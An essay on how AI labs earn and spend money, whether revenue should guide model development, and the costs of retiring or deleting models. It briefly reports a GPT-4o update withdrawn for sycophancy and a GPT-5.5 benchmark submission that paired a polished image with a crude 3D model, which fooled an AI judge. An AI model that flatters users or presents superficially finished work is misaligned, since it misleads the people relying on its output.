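# Market value as a guide to AI development, and how commercial incentives shape safety decisions

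## How AI labs earn money and which decisions that affects

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Google can fund its lab with revenue from search advertising and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they rely on money from investors and from customers who pay for their models' output. Those customers therefore have some influence over which models a lab builds, how long it keeps them running and how much time it spends checking them. People disagree about how much influence customers have and how much they should have.

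A lab trains a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of stored numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Serving a model means keeping it running on hardware so that people can use it. The lab pays for training before the model has any customers, and pays for serving as long as anyone uses it. Many recent models write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for clues to what the model is doing. Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

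### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because the company had to disclose them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted on 26 October 2026. A company files this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public.

Most of Anthropic's income comes from developers and businesses that connect their own software to Claude and pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard based on a draft of the filing, puts 2025 income at about $3.8 billion from pay-per-use sales and $789 million from subscriptions. Pay-per-use sales still made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*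 (2026). Nearly half of the 2025 sales went through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, which kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar.

Anthropic relies heavily on large business customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that by the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. But Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* found that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

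OpenAI began with a consumer product and has a different mix of revenue. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that business customers now bring in most of the revenue, according to a Russian-language article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI also began selling advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described that as an undesirable last resort. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief said in December that advertising was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. It is unclear whether that pace will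 last past the holidays. Because the advertiser pays rather than the user, advertising revenue reflects what the user's attention is worth to the advertiser, which may have little to do with what the answer was worth to the user.

### Where the money goes

Computing is by far the largest cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks this spending down into $2.38 billion for serving customers, at most $640 million for free access, and at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The $640 million and $5.93 billion figures are estimates.

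This might look like good news for experiments with no product attached, but I would be a poor guide to the company's motives.

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides capacity between training, research and serving, and much of the $5.93 billion presumably goes into the next models it hopes to sell. All three share one pool of hardware, and Anthropic reports that customers want more than it can supply, so a chip used for an experiment could otherwise be serving paying customers. Revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and every experiment that brings in no revenue lowers that ratio.

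The long-term contracts add a different pressure, because labs must reserve computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much of it customers will use. In its amended filing of early November, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. More than $70 billion falls due within twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027. It can leave the Amazon, Google or Microsoft contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach, and it owes the minimum payments even if it doesn't use the machines.

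So much of the revenue can disappear quickly while much of the cost remains. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. The estimate spreads most payments evenly over time, and the actual payments will be uneven, but it is hard to dispute that the costs exceed current revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

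The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after the listing. That is more than three times the commitments due in the next year. A company in that position could forgo a good deal of revenue for a while without running out of money, but it would still have to explain that choice to the investors who supplied the cash.

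### Four quantities that share a name

People use "market value" for at least four quantities, and these can move in opposite directions.

The price of the output is what a customer pays per token or per month. Prices have been falling. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for bulk work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. The lower price doesn't make Opus 5.5 less valuable than Opus 5. Price also understates what some buyers would have paid, because everyone on the same plan pays the same fee.

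A model's revenue is its price multiplied by the quantity sold. A lab would want this number to judge whether a model covers its costs, but it is hard to calculate. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes four tiers of Claude that power several products. When one monthly fee covers several models, someone has to decide how to divide both the fee and the cost of the research behind the models.

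Demand measured by use counts people or tokens, whether or not anyone pays. OpenAI's figures imply that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying. They make up nearly all of its users but bring in no subscription revenue. Use can also be lower than demand, as it is at Anthropic when the company runs out of hardware.

An AI lab's valuation is what investors will pay for a claim on everything it may earn in future, including from models not yet trained, so it provides very little information about any one system.

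Public-facing market value is what customers will pay for the output of a system offered to them. The closest measures are an individual model's price and revenue. A high valuation is not evidence that the public wants a given model, nor is a low price evidence that it doesn't.

### The size of the two companies

Anthropic's listing shows how loosely valuation is tied to sales. The company and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. About $79.4 billion of that came from shares sold by Anthropic, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, and the co-founders received the rest. A private placement with industrial partners raised another $26 billion.

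Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.27 trillion at the close on the shares then outstanding, or $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts options and other rights that may turn into shares. The diluted value was about $2 trillion at the opening price, so it fell by roughly $250 billion in a single session, far too fast for Claude's sales to explain the drop. Buyers of these shares get limited control, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

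OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until 2027, has published no comparable filing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion, leaving out stock pay |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Latest valuation | $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion fully diluted | $1.25 trillion |
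| Basis for the accounts | company filing | press reports of an investor presentation |
| Basis for the valuation | stock-market price | unnamed sources |

The two columns are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales. Anthropic's fees to those partners were less than 8% of its 2025 revenue, so subtracting them would not close the gap, though the correction to OpenAI's figure could be larger. OpenAI's operating loss also excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Under the usual definition, which includes such pay, the loss would be closer to $13.5 billion.

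Anthropic's figures deserve more trust than OpenAI's because US law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in its prospectus, although the SEC does not vouch for the document's accuracy. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation has no similar backing. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from the company, whose last confirmed valuation was $852 billion in March. OpenAI's more recent revenue figures are also less encouraging than its quarterly growth suggests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had held steady for two months.

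Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this came from debts that convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss is a better guide to whether selling Claude covers the cost of running the company.

### Systems that nobody outside can buy

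Labs also run models they do not sell. Some are research models or early versions of later products, and some do work for the lab itself. These models have no public price and no customers, so their market value is zero or undefined, though they may still be worth a great deal to the lab.

Anthropic sells Claude and also uses it to write software. It told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan built around AI systems that help to produce their own successors. If he is right, the most commercially important use of a model may be one that no customer pays for, and public sales would be a poor measure of what the lab would lose by giving up the model.

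### Five decisions

Money can affect a lab's decisions about what to train, whether and when to release the resulting model, how long to serve it, what to preserve, and what to publish.

When a lab chooses what to train, it commits computing power before the model earns any revenue. Considerations other than expected sales also affect this choice. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Once a model is finished, the lab can release it or shelve it, and a delay gives competitors time to win the customers.

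A released model takes up hardware for as long as the lab serves it. Retiring the model ends public access and frees the hardware. The lab can then keep the weights in storage or delete them. Deletion destroys the model unless another copy survives. People often call both retirement and deletion "shutting down" an AI system, although a lab can reverse a retirement if it has kept the weights.

A lab can publish how it trained a model, what it found in tests and which results it could not explain, or it can keep any of this private. Customers rarely pay for such reports, and competitors can read them for free.

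## Should market value guide what gets built?

Labs have more ideas for models than hardware to train and run them on, so they need some way of choosing. One proposal is to follow the money. Its defenders reason roughly as follows:

1. People pay for what benefits them.
2. Prices and revenue gather knowledge about people's needs that no planner has.
3. So a lab that follows revenue builds what benefits people.

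These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. A sale shows that one buyer expected to gain. To conclude that people in general benefit, a defender must also assume that the sale does little harm to anyone else and that larger benefits bring in more money. Most objections are to those two assumptions. The claim about knowledge is the strongest part of the argument.

### The case for following revenue

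Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy has to solve the problem of using knowledge scattered among millions of people. If one person knew everyone's wants and every available resource, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. Much of the scattered knowledge is about the moment, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Hayek thought this knowledge could never reach a central authority as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in the ways that matter.

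He uses tin to show how prices help. If a source of supply fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and tin users cut back or switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them need to know why.

An AI lab's staff don't know how long a freight company's clerks spend correcting customs forms, or what the company would do with the hours it saved. The company has a fair idea, and when it renews or cancels its subscription, the lab learns something it would struggle to find out by asking. Anthropic has thousands of large business customers, and no research committee has inside knowledge of that many businesses.

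The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, makes a related case in *New technologies and the sorting process of the market*. It argues that any new technology will solve some problems and fail at others, and nobody knows beforehand which. Firms should therefore try it on many problems, drop the uses that fail and expand the ones that work. Profit shows that a firm is solving a problem people want solved, and losses show that a use has failed. On this view, not knowing what AI is good for is a reason to rely on markets. The article's estimate of AI's abilities now looks too low, but its argument about sorting doesn't depend on that estimate.

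The case for using markets to sort projects is stronger. A market lets a firm serve an unusual need without first persuading a majority that the need is real. When a project fails, the investors who chose it lose their money, whereas committee members can keep a bad project going without losing any of their own.

Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that someone has to choose them. This concession matters more for AI than for a commodity like tin, because whether a training method will work or a model will stay within its instructions is largely a scientific question, and customers have no special insight into it.

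Hayek also warned against inferring too much from what consumers pay. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had written that when consumers value a product, they also value whatever went into making it. Hayek said this was untrue because an input's value also depends on how scarce it is. Similarly, someone who pays for a spreadsheet made by an AI isn't judging whether the training run behind it was worthwhile, which depends partly on what else the lab could have done with the chips.

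The Adam Smith Institute's own example also suggests that thin profits don't always mean a technology is a dead end. It describes high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares very quickly, as a success for markets. Competition has since removed the excess profits, perhaps pushing returns below the cost of capital, and small investors can trade more cheaply. If that account is right, the public gained while the profit disappeared. A firm's accounts leave out consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay.

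### Where money already serves as the yardstick

Some people in the industry have used earnings to judge how capable an AI system is. Whether anyone should build it is a different question, but the two are easy to confuse.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing Test" in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman's is whether an AI given $100,000 can make $1 million. The AI would have to research the market, devise a product, and work out how to manufacture and sell it. Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence". Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’ to Be Based on How...* objects that a product might sell without being good or helping anyone. That seems right, since a system that made $1 million selling useless pills would pass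 the test and show real competence.

OpenAI uses a similar idea to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition had legal consequences, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, was to lose its rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information that the two companies had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information based this on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The companies had not disclosed the agreement itself, so the threshold is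 well reported but not officially confirmed.

The AGI clause probably no longer applies. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive rights would last until OpenAI reached AGI, and the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have done so. In February 2026, they said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison interprets the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is gone.

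The profit threshold was an odd test of intelligence. Google has earned far more than $100 billion from search advertising, yet no one considers its search engine a general intelligence.

Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, from paid work. OpenAI describes a shift from exam-style questions toward "market-based evaluations" such as SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs with real payouts. It followed SWE-Lancer with a broader benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). *GDPval* covers the highest-earning knowledge occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

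Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) used real commissions for their Remote Labor Index. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, with a combined price of $143,991. One of its metrics, "dollars earned", adds up the original prices of the projects that an AI completes to a professional standard. The median project cost $200 and the mean was around $600, so a small number of expensive projects make up much of the combined price.

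| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | written by experts | finished freelance projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | a reasonable client would accept the work |
| Earlier best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Later best score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

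The later GDPval score comes from *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, in which OpenAI reported on its own model using its own benchmark. The later RLI score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) gave the RLI score as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* in July, and the Center now lists 15.8%.

Progress on both benchmarks has been fast, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the AI gets everything it needs in one set of instructions and never has to ask the client a question. The RLI also excludes physical labor and work done directly with clients, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, mostly as a tool to which people delegate separate tasks.

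The price of human work also doesn't seem to show how hard the work is for an AI. Brand and Burnham note that freelancers' fees in the RLI rise with the hours they spent, but the Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models finish some artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music reliably.

Different measures of economic value can also give conflicting results for the same model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship, tied for first place on a general index of ability. On Artificial Analysis' own adaptation of GDPval, however, Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo scale, which rates models from head-to-head comparisons. Astra also took fewer steps per task than Sol (24 against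 45), and OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for it. A lab guided by economic value would still have to decide whether Astra was an improvement.

### Whose money counts

How much people pay for a product depends on their income as well as how much it benefits them. Suppose a lab can build either an app that 1 million people will buy at $20 a month, or a diagnostic tool for 10 million people who can pay $2 a year. The app would earn $240 million a year and the tool $20 million, even though the tool would reach ten times as many people. If the tool catches serious diseases early, each of its users may also benefit far more than a typical user of the app, but they can't afford to pay more for it.

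A defender of markets can answer that both products can be built. If the tool costs less than $20 million a year to provide, some company can make a profit on it, and one underlying model might power both. This reply is fair when hardware is plentiful but weaker when labs are short of chips, as Anthropic says it is, because a lab could earn more by using the tool's chips for the app. Developing the tool may also require clinical trials that $20 million a year would never pay back.

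GDPval has the same bias. It covers occupations chosen by their total earnings, so a lab that trained its models to score well on it would be directing them toward the work the economy already spends the most on. This method excludes unpaid work, such as looking after a sick parent.

The person who pays for a product is often not the person who has to live with it. An employer may buy software that monitors its staff. The staff may hate it, but that won't reduce the seller's revenue unless they can make the employer cancel.

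Market value is a particularly awkward guide for models with open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. Cloud companies may charge for running such a model, but the developer can give it away and collect nothing. McKelvey, in *Generative AI might end up being worthless*, suggests that AI may turn out to be useful without being valuable to an owner. If the commercial firms failed, people would still have free tools that were good enough for many purposes, and he thinks this might be perfectly acceptable. Anthropic's sales make his doubts about whether AI firms can earn much look weaker, but they don't undermine his point about open models. He recalls that AI stocks briefly plunged when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that performed as well as commercial ones, so market value fell even though users had gained a good model.

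### Costs and benefits outside the price

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The factory's owners and customers have no financial reason to consider the smoke's harm to neighbors, so they make and buy more than they would if they had to pay for that harm. When the externality is a benefit, markets supply too little of whatever produces it.

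Some people would pay for an AI model that finds software flaws so they can fix them, and others would pay for it so they can break into computers. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that outside its normal safeguards, the model could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its own choosing in well-protected web browsers. An attacker's subscription adds as much to revenue as a defender's, and the owners of the computers have no part in the transaction. OpenAI made the public version refuse requests to write working attacks, which leaves some demand unmet. Legal risk and reputation presumably influenced that decision, but simply following sales would have favored meeting that demand.

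Basic research is the standard example of a beneficial externality. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson argued that a firm will pay for research only if it can capture enough of the gains. The results of basic research are hard to predict. They may become useful years later, in an unrelated industry, and other people can build on them for free. A project can therefore be worth much more to society than it costs and still lose money for whoever pays for it. Nelson expected firms with many different products to do more basic research because they are more likely to be able to use a surprising result.

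Kenneth Arrow added a problem with selling information in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). A buyer can't tell what a discovery is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Society gains most when everyone can use the discovery for free, but then the discoverer earns nothing from it. Patents help by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly, but they also limit use, and they help little with laws of nature or theorems.

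Labs nevertheless do some basic research. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Customers probably wouldn't pay for this result, but OpenAI published the proof on the page that advertised the model. Nelson and Arrow's argument suggests that commercial labs will do too little basic research, not that they will do none. The prime-number result suggests that research that impresses people may do best. A careful study that finds nothing, or explains why an older model misbehaved, makes a poor advertisement. Current revenue also leaves out what a model might be worth to researchers who want to examine it years from now.

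### When revenue becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Revenue tracks benefit fairly well as long as the easiest way to earn money is to help customers. A company that pushes hard enough on revenue will find other ways to earn it, such as making subscriptions difficult to cancel or writing longer answers for customers who pay by the token. It may also find that people like flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after training that drew on users' approval had helped make the model sycophantic.

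The RLI provides some evidence of how a measure can fail as systems improve. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it accepted about the same share of older models' work as people did, roughly 3%. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

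In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it from a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the file and inspect the geometry to catch this, and a client in a hurry might well have paid for the picture without checking.

Nobody had trained the models to please this judge, so this isn't a pure case of Goodhart's law. The Center mainly blames the judge's poor skill with design software. But customers have a similar problem whenever checking the work requires the expertise they were hoping to buy. The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking. Customers' payments may likewise be a decent guide to which of two systems is better but a poor guide to whether either is good.

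### Goods that a price misdescribes

The objections about income, externalities and targets all leave open the possibility that a better price would solve the problem. Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) challenges that by arguing that goods differ in how people should value them, as well as in how much. A person uses a tool, but respects a colleague and loves a friend. Market exchange suits things that people properly value for their use. The seller needn't ask why the buyer wants the item, and a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. Someone who would give up a friendship for the right sum has misunderstood what a friendship is, however large the sum.

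On this view, software that processes invoices is fine as a commodity, but a chatbot that lonely people pay for as a companion is a harder case. High revenue would show that they want it badly, but neither revenue nor a more accurate price would show whether the chatbot gives them something like friendship or keeps them from looking for friends. Similarly, if a lab sold its most reliable information about elections only to its richest subscribers, it would undermine the equal standing citizens are supposed to have, even if the pricing were efficient.

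An obvious objection is that chips are scarce. A lab that spends computing time on one system gives up another, so it has put a relative value on them. Anderson answers that people can make such choices by giving reasons to one another, as citizens do when they argue over a law, without first converting everything into money. A lab can use this answer to identify the decisions for which a sales figure is the wrong kind of evidence, but not to work out how many chips to set aside, and Anderson doesn't claim otherwise.

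### Can prices be repaired?

Defenders of markets usually respond to externalities by proposing to correct the price. Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments should tax activities that harm bystanders. If the tax equals the harm, the producer will take the harm into account. Liability has a similar effect because it makes a company compensate the people it has injured. Grants can pay for basic research, and governments or donors can buy on behalf of people too poor to pay. In 2009, for example, donors put up $1.5 billion to buy pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to supply them. Such a buyer could make the diagnostic tool more profitable than the app.

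Taxes and liability are worth having as corrections to market prices, but an official or expert committee has to work out the size of the tax, and prices were supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary. This is feasible for smoke, but much harder for a new AI model that has a small chance of contributing to a disaster, because there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate the tax. Liability is also limited in such cases, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

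The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Markets and Artificial Intelligence* argues that the law partly compels companies to seek profit, because directors owe a duty to shareholders. It warns that a powerful AI instructed to maximize shareholder value within the law might find loopholes faster than legislators could close them. Its example of a loophole is a strip of Yellowstone Park where, as a law professor noticed in 2005, prosecutors might be unable to try a murder. The argument is speculative, and it overstates the law as it applies to public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, whose directors must weigh other purposes. But it also applies to the proposal to correct prices with taxes and liability, since those laws could have loopholes too.

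The stronger defense of market value is that the alternatives also make mistakes. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched a national computer project built around logic programming, an approach that most of AI later left behind. In Britain, a skeptical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts in public funding for AI research. In a market with many investors, some will usually bet against the prevailing opinion, but when a single ministry decides what to fund, there may be nobody else with the money to show that it is wrong.

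Public funders have also been right when companies were not interested. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives government money, supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks while the technique was unfashionable. Neural networks are now the basis of every model the labs sell. So the record gives little support for leaving the choice entirely to companies or to public funders. It makes more sense to ask which decisions customers can judge well.

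### What market value measures well

Customers judge a product's value best when they use the output themselves, can check it, and must decide each month whether to keep paying. A company that uses a model to process invoices is close to an ideal judge. It can count the errors and the hours saved, and it bears most of the damage from mistakes. If it keeps renewing, the software is probably worth more to it than it costs.

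Customers are also good at comparing similar products. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at about 40% of the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63). Law firms and call centers can find out for themselves whether that holds for drafting contracts or answering complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic will learn more from which customers switch than from the index.

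Revenue is also a useful check on researchers' enthusiasm. They get attached to their projects, and a high benchmark score can persuade them that a product is ready when it isn't. If a lab's staff are certain that accountants need their new tool, but the accountants stop using it when the free trial ends, the staff have probably overestimated the need for it.

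## Is a system discarded when its output cannot be sold?

Some models never find customers, and others lose them when something better or cheaper comes along. One argument predicts what happens next:

1. Computing power is scarce.
2. Labs give it to the systems that bring in money.
3. So a system whose output nobody will buy gets none.
4. Labs discard the systems that get none.

The first premise is currently hard to dispute. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies are short of processing power for both research and products.

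The second premise is too strong. Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to work other than serving customers, and a lab can justify running a model that writes its code or produces training examples for another model. So the argument can apply only to systems that neither customers nor the lab's own staff have much use for.

The fourth premise depends on what "discard" means. A lab that shelves or retires a model can still keep its weights in storage. A shortage of processors is a good reason to shelve or retire a model but not to delete it, because stored weights use disk space and no processors.

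The labs' vocabulary can obscure this. OpenAI uses "shutdown" for the point at which a model stops accepting requests through its standard application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their software to its models. But according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after that date. OpenAI could hardly offer this if shutdown meant deletion.

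### What it costs to keep a model

Serving a model costs far more than storing it. Labs rarely disclose the size of their models, but Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gives an unofficial figure of more than 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights, for the original GPT-4. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model fill 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. Storing them costs $46 a month at $0.023 per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage.

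To serve the model, the lab has to load the weights into the memory of specialized processors. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 2,256 gigabytes, enough for the weights and a little working space. If each processor rents for $2.50 an hour, the total is $40 an hour, or about $29,200 a month. The lab owes this even if it has no customers, and it is more than 600 times the cost of storage. Real prices vary, and a lab can compress the weights to fit on fewer processors, but neither is likely to eliminate a difference that large.

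The 16 processors can answer many people at once, so a popular model costs little per user. A model with few users needs the same minimum hardware. This helps explain why Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes the cost of keeping models available as growing roughly in line with the number of models.

A small group of devoted users could still cover the $29,200 minimum. It would take 1,460 subscribers at $20 each if all of that money went toward hardware. But when processors are scarce, a model has to do more than cover its costs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving paying customers. At that ratio, the same 16 processors could bring in about $200,000 a month running a current model. An extra set of processors may earn less than the average set, but a lab can still have a financial reason to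 retire a model that pays for itself.

Deleting the weights would save only another $46 a month. If the model cost $50 million to train, ten years of storage would add about 0.01% to that. Retraining also might not reproduce the same model, because training involves random choices that affect the result. Revenue can therefore explain why a lab retires a model, but hardly why it would delete one.

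The main exceptions are unfinished and experimental models. Labs save copies of a model throughout training and run many experiments they never intend to release. Storing 10,000 copies as large as the one in the example would cost $460,000 a month, so a lab would have a financial reason to delete them. Most experimental models are much smaller, but there are many of them, and few people outside the lab would know if they were deleted.

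The $46 also leaves out two costs, the first of which is protecting the weights from theft. In "Securing AI Model Weights" (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal a lab's weights. Guarding against them takes skilled staff, and half of one engineer's time could easily cost more than $100,000 a year. But a lab has to protect its current models anyway, so one more archived model should add little to that cost. An archived model is also easier to protect than one in service, because the lab can disconnect it from any network.

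The second cost is the upkeep of software. Weights are useless without the code that runs them, compatible supporting software, and chips that can run it. Readers of Mowshowitz on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this matters. One suggested restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously, and someone replied that the cost of computing would be negligible but the cost of reinstalling the supporting software might not be. In the example, using 16 processors for one day a month costs only $960, and the engineers' time could well cost more.

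### Five models that labs withdrew or never released

The table shows how the labs' decisions affected the models. Anthropic made an exception to its usual practice for Claude Opus 3, in the last row.

| System | What the lab did | What is public about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | withdrew it from the API in July 2025 and set June 2026 for its removal from ChatGPT | ChatGPT still used them after the API withdrawal; later fate not disclosed |
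| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it, and removed it again in February 2026 | still in use through the API after the second removal |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | reportedly finished training it but did not release it | not disclosed |
| Sora (OpenAI) | announced the end of the app and API in March 2026 | not disclosed |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | announced it, then dropped the release | not disclosed |
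| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to subscribers | preserved under a public commitment |

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", and its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) warned that the model might not stay in the API because it needed so much computing power. *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the price for developers as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. OpenAI's replacement, GPT-4.1, cost $2 and $8. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* described the newer model as similar or better on many key capabilities and far cheaper. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* quotes the presenters joking, "We need those GPUs [processors] back".

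OpenAI's own test results favored GPT-4.1 less clearly than its recommendation did. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on a standard test of repairing software, against 38% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did better on graduate-level science questions and on OpenAI's hard test of following instructions. On the freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer, GPT-4.5 completed work worth about $186,000 and GPT-4.1 about $176,000. No model in OpenAI's comparison did better than GPT-4.5 on those jobs. A lab that judged models only by the market value of their output would have kept GPT-4.5, but OpenAI also had to consider what the output cost to produce.

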